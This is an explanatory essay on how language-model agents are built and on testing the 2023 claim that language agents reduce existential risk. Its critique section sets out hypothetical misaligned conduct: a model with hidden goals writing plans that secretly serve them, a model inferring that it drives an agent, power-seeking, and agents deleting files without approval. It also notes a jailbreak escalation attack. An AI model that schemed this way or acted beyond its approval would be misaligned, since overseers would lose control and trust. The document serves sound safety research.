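# Testing safety claims about language-model agents

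## What a language-model agent is and what its architecture determines

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, gives it memory and tools, and acts on its output. A language model by itself takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless that information is included in the next prompt. The program around the model keeps records, adds a selection of them to the prompt, carries out the commands that the model writes, and feeds the results back in. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web and work with outside services.

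An agent's architecture is the design of this surrounding program: what it stores, what text it gives the model, which tools it makes available, and what it does with each output. A scaffold (developers also say "harness") is a concrete implementation of an architecture in which a user can run different models. A bare model is a language model that answers a prompt directly, without a scaffold.

Some designers and philosophers make architectural claims, meaning they hold that an agent has a safety property because of how it is built. In 2023, for instance, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that humans are less likely to lose control of agents that keep their goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Whether such a claim can be true depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the program around the language model determines. The easiest way to see this is to follow one task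 through the program.

### One task through the loop

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how it handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

Codex puts the user's request at the end of a list, which becomes one long prompt for the model. Before the request, the list contains a system message, the definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of which folders the agent can write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. Each message has a role that marks how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

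The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, the tool is the command line and the command is `cat README.md`, which prints the file. At this point the model has only written text. Codex runs the command, adds the command and the printed file to the end of the list, and sends the longer list back to the model, whose next output can draw on the README's contents. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times in one turn, until the model writes a closing message that the diagram is in place. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, Codex adds that message to the end of the same list and the loop starts again.

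The architecture gives the user's goal no special status. The goal is one item in a growing list, and the model receives the whole list again at every call. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) includes Google's Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Block's Goose among the many popular agents with the same core design.

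### The generative agents of 2023

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind an earlier and more elaborate design. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built twenty-five characters for Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the computer game The Sims. They wanted the characters to behave believably rather than do useful work. Every character used the same model, a version of ChatGPT called gpt3.5-turbo, but had its own store of text. The store began as a paragraph of description (John Lin keeps a pharmacy, loves his family, knows his neighbour Yuriko well), which the program split at the semicolons into separate first memories.

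Park and colleagues call this store the memory stream. It is a list of sentences, each with the time at which the program recorded it and the time at which the program last retrieved it. Most of the entries are observations, for example that Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries, or that the refrigerator is empty. The list soon outgrows what the model can take in, so the program ranks the entries against the situation at hand:

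score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the entry was last retrieved, so an entry not retrieved for a day keeps about 89% of its recency value. The model rates the entry's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the program stores it. Cleaning the room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. For relevance, the program converts the entry and the current situation into vectors that represent their meaning and computes their cosine similarity. It then rescales all three quantities to run from 0 to 1, gives each a weight of 1, and copies as many of the top entries into the prompt as will fit.

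Two other routines also add entries to this list. One runs when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program sends the model the latest 100 entries and asks which three high-level questions those entries could answer. It then retrieves entries relevant to each question, asks the model for insights that cite the supporting entries by number, and stores the insights as "reflections". One reflection was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification.

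The other routine is planning. Park and colleagues added it because a model that gets only Klaus's background and the time of day will have him eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. The program has the model draft each day in five to eight pieces, break those into hours, and break the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, the program records what the character can see and prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the character reacts, the model revises the plan from that moment on.

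Park and colleagues gave Isabella, a character who works at Hobbs Cafe, a one-sentence intention to hold a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. With that intention in her memory, the model generated actions for her that included inviting friends and customers and spending an afternoon decorating. The invitations entered the other characters' memory streams as observations, which could then be included in the prompts used to generate those characters' plans and conversations.

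### Coding agents in 2026

In Smallville, the program set the order of work. It required a plan, triggered reflection, and moved the character along the plan by default. In most coding agents now, the program sets much less of the order. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that in nine of them the model can freely choose the next tool. In Codex CLI, planning is itself a tool, `update_plan`, and the loop Bolin describes does not require the model to call it.

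There are exceptions, and scaffolds differ in almost everything else too. Six of those that Rombaut examined give an idea of the range:

| Scaffold | What selects the next step | Tools the model can call | When the history gets too long | What carries over between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | The user | 0 | A model summarises older messages | A settings file that the user writes |
| Agentless | A fixed series of scripts | 0 or 1 | Does not arise: every call stands alone | Cached results only |
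| mini-swe-agent | The model | 1 | The program crashes | Nothing |
| Gemini CLI | The model | 17 or more | A model summarises, and an extra call checks for lost information | Notes that the model adds to a file |
| Codex CLI | The model | About 20 or more | A summary replaces the history at a set length | Notes that a background process extracts from past sessions |
| Cline | The model | 27 or more | The model can call for a summary itself | Rule files that the model writes |

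The tool counts are a little misleading, because one tool can allow many actions. The only tool in mini-swe-agent, which its developers released as the simplest complete scaffold, is a command line, which lets a model read, search, edit and run almost anything.

The models have changed as well. Park and colleagues used a general chat model and left the organising to the program. Developers now train models to work inside the loop, so some of an agent's behaviour comes from that training and not from the scaffold's code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test of coding agents on long-running software projects, describes the model in Codex CLI as trained to work across several context windows (a context window is the most text a model can process in one call). Rombaut found evidence of such training in Codex CLI's code. When the program shortens the history in the middle of a task, it reinserts the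 initial context where the model has been trained to expect it.

Agents routinely shorten their histories. In the versions that *SWE-Milestone* covers, Claude Code began doing so at about 160,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and Codex CLI at about 245,000. The usual method, compaction, replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive it. Codex CLI now uses a variant in which OpenAI's server sends back a shorter list with an encrypted item that, as Bolin puts it, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". A current agent's memory can therefore include content that a user who opens the stored history cannot read, unlike a Smallville character's memory, which was entirely in plain sentences.

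Notes that outlast a session are usually plain text. Claude Code keeps a file of notes the model has made while working, such as the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. It also loads CLAUDE.md, a file in which the user writes standing instructions. A single agent may also contain several agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how Claude Code can start sub-agents, each with its own prompt, tool list, choice of model and permission settings. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and the main model receives only a summary at the end.

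### What the program fixes and what the model contributes

For all their variety, these scaffolds divide the work at the same place. Let *s* stand for everything the agent has stored at some moment. The program assembles a prompt from it, *A*(*s*). The model *M* takes the prompt and produces an output *y*. The program acts on *y*, obtains some result *r*, and updates the store:

prompt = *A*(*s*),  *y* ~ *M*(prompt),  new *s* = *U*(*s*, *y*, *r*)

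*A* and *U* are ordinary code, so a developer can read them to find out what they will do. *M* is a trained network, and "~" means that *y* is drawn from a probability distribution that the program does not specify. The program therefore determines which text reaches the model and what happens to the model's output, but not what the model does with the text.

Rombaut reports that in one configuration of Agentless, the model calls an editing tool that always replies that the edit succeeded, whatever the model wrote. The program around the model applies the edits only afterwards. The model's only information about the state of the file is what the program sends it.

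Storing an instruction for an agent does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats CLAUDE.md and its own saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration". If a user writes in CLAUDE.md that the agent must never run a certain command, the program gives the model that instruction at the start of every session, but the model may still output the command. To block the command regardless, Anthropic directs users to a hook, which is code that the program runs before it executes a tool call. Codex CLI combines an instruction with enforcement. The prompt lists the folders the model may write to, and an operating-system sandbox separately restricts access to files. Without the sandbox, the limit would depend entirely on how the model responded to the instruction.

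Over a long run the division becomes less clear, because much of *s* is the model's own earlier output. Smallville's program ranks memories by a fixed formula, but the model generates one of the formula's three terms. In a scaffold that compacts by summary, code determines when to compact and a model writes the summary. If the summary omits a user's instruction, the instruction can drop out of the prompt even though the program is working as intended.

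The functional role of a stored sentence is how it changes the agent's later decisions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the program gives stored beliefs, desires and plans their roles by specifying how the model processes them, so that these roles are "enforced by the architecture". This is partly right for Isabella's party. The code guarantees that the intention is in her memory stream and that the formula will rank it. Once a plan exists, the code also moves her through it unless the model's output calls for a change. But nothing in the code makes the model respond to a prompt that mentions a party by having her invite people. That response came from the model, and another model in the same scaffold might have planned an ordinary day at the café.

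Architectural claims therefore depend on different parts of the agent. A claim that depends only on *A* and *U*, such as the claim that an agent cannot write outside certain folders, holds for any model in the scaffold, provided the code is sound. The claim that a stored goal governs what the agent does also depends on *M*, so evidence for it from one model does not necessarily apply to another.

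## The 2023 argument that language agents are safe by construction

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the rise of agents like the characters of Smallville should lower a reasonable estimate of the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by a factor of about ten. They base this conclusion on the way such agents store their goals. A misalignment catastrophe, in their sense, is one in which humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with permanent and disastrous results for humanity. They define an AGI as an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They leave aside catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose.

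The argument, published in *AI & Society* in 2023, is that agents whose goals are written in plain language avoid or ease three difficulties that developers face when they train AI systems. Each difficulty makes it harder to build a "fully aligned" system, meaning one with an acceptably low probability of seeking power.

### Three training problems and a plain-language remedy

To train a neural network, a developer writes a function that scores its behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to improve the score. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that function and what the developer wanted. In an example that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Popov and colleagues (2017), the developers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead, which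 also raised its bottom face. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, another system got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

With a language agent, the user would write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". The language model would then use common sense to plan the task, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

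Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward function is right. The system learns a goal that differs from the intended one but still does well in training, so the difference shows only in new circumstances. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When moved to an environment with few chests and many keys, the agents turned out to have two goals, opening chests and collecting keys, though the keys were only a means of opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this disturbing because power is a useful means to almost any end, so a system that treats means as ends might come to pursue power for its own sake.

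The same problem arises when two features always occur together in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a user can tell a language agent which feature matters, and can tell it that keys are only useful for opening chests.

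A system is uninterpretable to the extent that people cannot understand how it produces its outputs. This makes misalignment harder to catch, though it does not cause it, just as hiring discrimination would be harder to catch if nobody could ask an employer for reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in an important match. Live commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal to AlphaGo's victory. A language agent, by contrast, keeps its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences that anyone can read. The network that generates those sentences remains opaque, but so do a person's neurons, and others can still follow that person's reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that their approach may make little progress on understanding the network itself, and they present it as a way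 round that problem.

One difficulty is that developers still train the language model inside the agent with mathematical objectives, and the paper itself lists language models among the systems where this has gone wrong. Under reward misspecification, it cites a finding that models trained on human approval tend to answer differently depending on what they expect the user to think. Under goal misgeneralisation, it cites InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but which also explained how to steal without getting caught. An agent built on such a model may have a clear goal in its memory, but the model that interprets the goal still has tendencies from its training.

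### The model inside the agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry. Suppose an agent runs on a future model, "GPT-10", that has unexpectedly developed goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals.

They think this would be very difficult for the model. Nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. It therefore has no incentive to mislead and doesn't know how each answer would steer the agent. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

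The 2023 paper also suggests precautions in case its argument is wrong. Developers could keep GPT-4 as the reasoning component and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. An older model could grade each plan for danger, and the program could block any plan that fails. The program could also run ten copies of the model and act only if all ten recommend the same plan.

When the authors posted the argument on an internet forum, one reader doubted that the model would stay unaware of the agent. The authors answered that to exploit an agent, a model would have to work out from a prompt that an agent with real powers had sent it, form a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan where it could find it again but observers could not. The reader thought the first step would be easy because an agent's prompts are long, contain a good deal of text that the model itself might have written,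 and list approaches that have already failed, all of which suggests that the model is being called in a loop. The reader also questioned whether the model needed to store anything. If a context leads the model to a plan, it only has to keep the context similar enough to reach the same plan on the next call.

The argument has a gap. Fixed weights and a readable memory rule out a hidden record of a plan, but not a disposition to come up with the same plan every time.

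### The probabilities

The baseline comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into steps and gave each a probability conditional on the steps before it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the four steps that follow the development of AGI. They say that language agents make the first and third "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely, and they don't change the probability of the fourth. They find it hard to assign precise probabilities, so they give two illustrations. In one, a very substantial reduction divides the probability by ten and a moderate one halves it. In the other, the reductions are 50% and 25%.

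| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI with an acceptably low probability of seeking power is much harder to build than similar AGI without it | .4 | .04 | .2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | .65 | .325 | .49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | .4 | .04 | .2 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | .95 | .95 | .95 |
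| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The large reductions lower the risk by a factor of 200 (10 × 2 × 10) and the modest ones by a factor of a little over 5. The "one order of magnitude" in the main claim is a factor of 10, which lies between the two illustrations but follows from neither. All these figures are based on the authors' judgement, rather than on measurements, of how well the three remedies work. They are numerical versions of the words "very substantially" and "moderately".

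The third step deserves more suspicion than the others. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so this one applies only if safe AGI has proved much harder to build and some systems already seek power. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the probability because people, or weaker AI systems, could read a dangerous agent's plans and disable it. But if plain-language instructions have failed to keep agents from seeking power, there is more reason to doubt that their stored text reveals what they will do. The reduction makes sense if the agents seek power openly, for instance because someone gave them a careless goal and the plan spells out the consequences, but much less sense if the language model itself causes the power-seeking.

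The estimates also depend on a forecast of which systems people will build. The authors expect language agents to be widespread because they are more capable than rival designs and easier to use, because governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand, and because the safety benefits will attract investment. Suppose that AGI will consist either of language agents or of other systems, that the first step has a probability of zero for language agents, and that Carlsmith's .4 still holds for everything else. The overall figure then falls to .04 only if there is a 90% chance that AGI will consist of language agents. The modest reduction, to .2, requires a 50% chance. If language agents are less than perfectly safe, both percentages must be higher.

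A critic on another forum pressed this point by describing a language model that developers train with human feedback to behave as an agent and then leave to operate in the world. One of the authors replied that they did not mean this kind of system, and referred the critic to Park and colleagues' design. The author added that the argument would still hold if other designs, or even some language agents, were unsafe, because its point was that there are safer ways to set up a language agent. The critic answered that the other designs still affect the probability of catastrophe.

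The critic is right that a safe design lowers the overall risk only to the extent that people use it. Coding agents, which use specially trained models, have also moved closer to the case the critic describes.

### The inverted task list

The most searching exchange on the first forum began when a reader complained that the authors had put their claims too strongly. The reader noted that there were only a few papers on language agents and that none, to the reader's knowledge, proved that every such agent has a given property. The reader asked the authors to distinguish more clearly between properties that had been observed, properties that had been proved, and properties they were claiming.

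Most of the argument falls into the last group. Park and colleagues observed characters who made plans and acted on them. Anyone can read the Smallville code to see how a stored sentence reaches the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that the sentence then has the effect its wording suggests, and they further infer that this will hold for AGI. They report running only one test themselves, in which they tried to reproduce with GPT-4 a finding that biased prompts lead models to give misleading reasons. They say the effect did not appear, and they published no data.

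The reader offered a deliberately perverse counterexample to the claim that functional roles are "enforced by the architecture". BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a queue of tasks. Suppose a programmer wraps the queue in a function that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when the agent retrieves it. The agent works as before, but anyone who reads the queue will see the opposite of what the agent is going to do. The reader thought that stored English would usually have its ordinary meaning, but that nobody could assume it always does.

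The reader was inclined to agree with the authors about keys and chests. In a quick test, GPT-4 described taking only two keys after the reader specified that any key opens any chest and works only once. This is mild support at best, because GPT-4 was only describing what to do and wasn't actually collecting keys.

The authors agreed that their claims would need empirical verification. They also clarified that the functional role of stored text can differ between architectures, but that each agent's architecture fixes this role in a way that makes the agent relatively easy to interpret. In the inverted agent, the stored sentence "Do not write a poem about existential risk" amounts to a plan to write the poem, and someone who knows the architecture can tell. They said that every language agent has a translation function, recoverable from its architecture, that gives the meaning of what the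 agent stores. They considered this enough to make an agent interpretable and to let people write goals directly into it.

The reply does work for the inverted queue. The program's update rule *U* inverts each task, and its prompt-building rule *A* reverses the inversion before the model receives the task. An auditor who reads the code can write down the rule "negate every entry" and apply it to the whole queue. The auditor can also decode a store that uses abbreviations or a cipher, provided the program contains the key.

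But this translation only covers how a stored sentence reaches the prompt. As with Isabella's party, what the agent then does depends on the model. Suppose one model always obeys a stored "Ask before deleting files", while another in the same scaffold doesn't ask when the files look temporary. An auditor would recover the same translation from *A* and *U* in both cases, although the sentence restrains one agent more than the other. The reply assumes that the model will interpret the sentence in its ordinary sense and give it the weight the designer intended.

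Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could respond by counting the model as part of the architecture. Some kind of translation would then exist almost by definition, since the program and the network together determine how likely the agent is to give each response. But finding that translation would require understanding the network or running a great many trials. The authors recommend language agents partly because such agents seem to make understanding the network unnecessary, and they agreed that the empirical verification these trials would provide had yet to be done.

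A model may also translate the same instruction differently in different contexts. For example, it could follow "Ask before deleting files" in a short prompt but neglect it when it appears among hundreds of tool results.

The ordinary reading is still a reasonable default. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them to follow instructions, so a model that receives a request for a poem will usually write one. But nobody can tell from the code how often the default fails or under what conditions, and in an argument about catastrophe, rare failures may be the ones that matter. The published version of the paper softens the abstract to say that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs", where the forum version said that they have them. It leaves the sentence about functional roles unchanged.

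### Earlier proposals and later statements

Others had already proposed making AI safer by changing how its parts are arranged. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides the work among separate roles. Generative models propose a variety of plans, independent critics help choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. A plan has to be readable because a different component must act on it. The same model could fill every role, so the safety is supposed to come from the relationships between the roles. Drexler was unenthusiastic about agents built on language models, which he called "opaque, unitary" and perhaps not the best place to start. Brendon Wong called designs of this kind "safety-first cognitive architectures" and was working on an open agency that could be built entirely with existing technology.

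Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have both returned to the subject since their 2023 paper. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that aligning AI systems is likely to make people less safe overall, because of what malicious users could do with them. In a reply, Kirk-Giannini restated that the 2023 paper's central claim was about humans losing control of AGI. Goldstein's later work is less hopeful about alignment in general. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) defend several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive by aligning powerful AI, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier confidence that people can simply tell an agent what to do.

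### Four predictions

Researchers cannot check the authors' probabilities directly, but the argument behind them depends on four claims about how agents behave, and researchers can test each claim on existing agents.

1. Stored text governs behaviour. If someone changes a goal or belief in an agent's memory and leaves everything else alone, the agent's later actions should change in the way the new wording suggests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need this when they say that people can determine an agent's goal by looking at its stored beliefs and desires. An agent that carries on as before after such a change would count against them.

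2. Agents act on the plans and reasons they write. The paper makes a fairly precise claim here: if someone asks GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers will reliably correlate with the changes it would make to the plan in different situations. The reduction in Carlsmith's third step depends on this prediction, because a monitor that reads plans can only stop a dangerous action if the plan reveals it.

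3. Agents pursue plain-language goals as people meant them, including in situations unlike those in their training. The reductions in the first two steps depend on this. The authors admit that it could fail in an extreme case. They imagine an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with humans, that discovers an intelligent form of life which the mining harms. They see a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a human might do the same.

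4. The model inside has no idea that it drives an agent. The authors rely on this to dismiss the worry about GPT-10. It is partly a claim about what the prompt contains, and coding agents such as Codex CLI already put tool definitions and file permissions there. It is also a claim about what a model can infer when nobody tells it anything, and about whether it behaves differently as a result.

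## How to test a claim about an agent's architecture

No single test covers all four of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's predictions. A researcher can change an agent's stored goal or plan and watch what the agent does, but can't edit the model's knowledge in the same way, so a claim about the model's awareness has to rely on less direct evidence. Testing a claim that good behaviour carries over to new conditions requires comparing behaviour across conditions. A claim about the program alone may not need an experiment.

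| What the claim is about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | The agent cannot write outside one folder | Reading the code, or proving something about it |
| How the model treats text | A stored rule makes the agent ask before it deletes files | Changing the text and observing the agent |
| What the model knows or aims at | The model does not know that it drives an agent | Several indirect tests that agree |
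| Transfer between configurations | A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat also refuses them in a scaffold | Running both configurations and comparing them |

The same claim can belong in different rows, depending on how the rule is implemented. For example, "the agent always asks before deleting" is a claim about the program if a hook enforces the rule, but a claim about the model if the rule is only written in a stored note.

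Claims about the program are the easiest to settle. Rombaut backed every claim about the 13 scaffolds with file paths and line numbers from a fixed version of the code, so anyone can check them. A developer can go further and prove mathematically that no model output, including those that never came up in testing, will make the program take a forbidden step. The proof holds only if its assumptions about the operating system and other surrounding software are correct. Both methods require the source code, so Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code, which Anthropic distributes as a compiled program. Someone has to repeat the check whenever the developers change the code.

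### Changing one part of the agent

An intervention changes one part of the agent and holds the rest fixed. The simplest is to remove a component, such as a memory file, a planning tool or a stored rule. The tester runs the agent many times on a task with the component and many times without it, using the same model and settings, and compares the two sets of runs. If behaviour changes, the component made a difference, but the tester still doesn't know how. Removing a memory file, for example, also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, which could itself change behaviour. If behaviour stays the same, the component may be useless, or another part of the agent may be doing the same job. Rombaut cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2026) changed coding agents' prompts to add or remove the writing of software tests. The share of problems solved changed by at most 2.6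 percentage points.

The tester learns more by altering a stored text than by removing it, because the tester can predict a particular change from the new wording. The tester can corrupt the text with wrong details, swap it for a text from another run, or negate it. For example, if the tester changes the backup's location in a note from folder A to folder B, an agent that relies on the note should look in B. Corruption can mislead the tester if the damaged text simply confuses the model, since almost any damage might then make performance worse. Swapping partly avoids this problem because the new text is as natural in style as the original.

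Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents that move around small grid worlds described in text. They inserted the beginning of the model's reasoning from one decision into another, then forced the model to choose an action. The action followed the transplanted reasoning. This swap shows that written reasoning can determine an action, but not that the reasoning mentions everything the action depends on. Editing the network's internal activity during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the action.

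A tester also has to find every copy of the text. If a rule appears both in a memory file and earlier in the conversation, changing only the file may not change the model's behavior, even though the model is following the rule. In Codex CLI, an outside tester may be unable to change every copy because the shortened history can contain an encrypted item.

### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space in a project folder, and its memory contains the rule "Ask before deleting". A tester runs the task 100 times in each of four conditions: with the rule, without it, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in its place, and with the rule reversed to "Delete without asking". The tester counts the runs in which the agent deletes a file without approval. The table gives invented results for two agents that use the same scaffold with different models.

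| Stored text | Agent A: unapproved deletions in 100 runs | Agent B: unapproved deletions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule present | 2 | 2 |
| Rule removed | 3 | 60 |
| Irrelevant text | 2 | 58 |
| Rule negated | 2 | 95 |

The agents look equally safe when the rule is present, but only agent B depends on it. Agent A requests approval with or without the rule, presumably because of its training, and does so even when its memory contains an instruction not to. If compaction drops the rule from B's history, B's unapproved deletions will rise from 2 in 100 runs to about 60 in 100. The same loss will not change A's behavior.

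The irrelevant sentence tests whether any extra sentence in that position makes the model more careful. The tester would suspect this if the irrelevant sentence had also kept B's deletions down to 2 or 3. The negated rule tests whether the model responds to the rule's meaning or only to its topic. If B had deleted files in just 2 of those runs, merely mentioning deletion might have been enough to make it cautious.

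Agent A is the safer of the two, but its result is evidence against the prediction that stored text governs behaviour. A test that measures only how often an agent does harm will give A a good score without testing the architectural claim. A's result also covers only one task, and the rule might still matter for files that the model would otherwise delete.

### Comparing scaffolds and models

A tester can find out what a scaffold contributes by running the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, and what a model contributes by running several models in one scaffold. Ideally the tester runs every model in every scaffold, because a scaffold that makes one model more careful may have no effect on another.

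Researchers have often changed the scaffold and the model at the same time. Rombaut points to a study that compared two scaffolds, OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3. If the two agents behave differently, the comparison can't show whether the scaffold or the model is responsible. Even with the same model, two scaffolds usually differ in several ways, so Rombaut suggests comparing agents that have identical tools but different loops, or identical loops but different ways of shortening the history. If developers trained the model for one of the scaffolds, a poor result in another may be partly due to the lack of such training.

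Comparisons between models also tend to include few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if stored records of agents' actions are safe, and another, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off in which models that were good at recognising harmless records tended to be less safe on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64 (on a scale from −1 to 1), but with 18 models it was +0.02. In a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

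A researcher who looks at the data before deciding what to compare can easily report one of these accidents as a discovery. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers record their hypotheses, comparisons and thresholds in a dated document before they collect any data. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but had no independent proof of the dates and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory.

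Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) pre-registered part of their UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, then tested whether the models answered reading questions more accurately when a correct answer would earn money for a preferred recipient. Because they used two sets of questions, they lowered the usual significance threshold from .05 to .025. On one set, a model did slightly worse for recipients it preferred, with a p-value of .044 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real relationship). This missed the threshold, but the result on the other set met it. Readers can trust the stricter threshold because the researchers chose it beforehand.

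### Searching for failures and watching real use

The designs so far start from tasks the tester has chosen for comparison. Someone trying to break the agent instead decides what counts as a failure, tries one approach after another, and builds on whatever nearly worked. A single success refutes a claim that the agent never fails in that way.

A deliberate search for failures can find ones that ordinary testing would miss. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an attack on GPT-4, now an old model, that gradually escalated a conversation by drawing on the model's own replies and succeeded 56% of the time. The attackers chose the conversations to make GPT-4 fail, so this figure does not estimate how often it failed in ordinary use. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be robust or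 the attackers may have lacked time, skill or access.

Observation in use has the opposite strengths, because developers collect logs of what agents do for real users, so the tasks are realistic and occur at their real frequency. Someone has to read the steps as well as the outcomes because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out, an agent can score well on its task while doing something harmful or dangerous along the way. For example, it might delete a user's backups before successfully repairing a program.

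But we can rarely tell from logs why an agent behaved as it did, because nobody held other factors fixed. Agents with a stored rule might delete fewer files, for example, because careful users both write more rules and set safer tasks. Observation also comes too late for some purposes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

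### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,  so for small *p*,  *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the bound 3/n is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. At that rate, an agent used 10,000 times a day would fail about 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

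Long tasks make small probabilities matter more. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

For the risk over the whole task to stay below 1%, the chance of a harmful action at each step would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 steps without a harmful action to support that. But real steps are not independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models make more mistakes once their earlier replies contain errors. If harmful actions cluster in the same way, fewer runs will contain one than if steps were independent, but those runs will tend to contain several.

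The assumption that runs are independent is a bigger problem. Running the disk-space task 300 times tests the agent on only one folder, one set of files and one request. This gives a good estimate of the failure rate in that scenario but very little information about others.

Suppose a tester writes 10 scenarios and runs each 30 times without a failure. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, the tester has closer to 10 observations than to 300. An agent that always fails in 26% of possible scenarios has about a 5% chance of passing 10 picked at random, and testers rarely pick at random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

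Agent A made 3 unapproved deletions without the rule and 2 with it, a difference far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the rule runs from about 4 percentage points fewer deletions to about 7 more, so the rule could be preventing a fair number of deletions that 100 runs are too few to detect.

Equivalence testing deals with this. Before the experiment, the tester decides how large a difference would matter, and afterwards checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Agent A's results show that the versions with and without the rule are equivalent at a margin of 10 points, but not at 5. For a margin of 1 point, the tester would need about 1,500 runs of each version, even if both turned out to have a deletion rate of exactly 2%. The negated rule gives further reason to call A's rule idle, since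 reversing a rule that the model was following should have had a large effect.

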